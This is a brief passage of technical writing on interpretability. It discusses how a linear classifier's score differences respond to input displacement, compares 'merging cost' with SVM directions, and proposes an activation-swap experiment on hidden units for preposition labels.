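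If a linear classifier has weight vectors $w_a$ and $w_b$ for two labels, displacing its input by $\delta$ changes the difference between their scores by $(w_a-w_b)^{\top}\delta$. Merging cost will predict this change well only if $w_a-w_b$ points in nearly the same direction as the pairwise SVM's weight vector.

The comparison should record which label gains as well as how much changes. When Chlenski and colleagues removed sentences from a prompt, agreement between open language models was high on how far this moved their internal vectors (a median score of 0.84), but much lower on how well the movement lined up with the direction that decides the answer (0.20).

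Even a clear result would describe what the classifiers' outputs respond to, not what their hidden units compute. To study the hidden units, a researcher could adapt the swaps that He and colleagues used. The researcher would take two prepositions with the same distances but different merging costs, copy the activations of a few hidden units from one to the other, and check whether the predicted label changes accordingly. If copying the same few units had this effect across many such pairs, the network would have an internal counterpart of merging cost.
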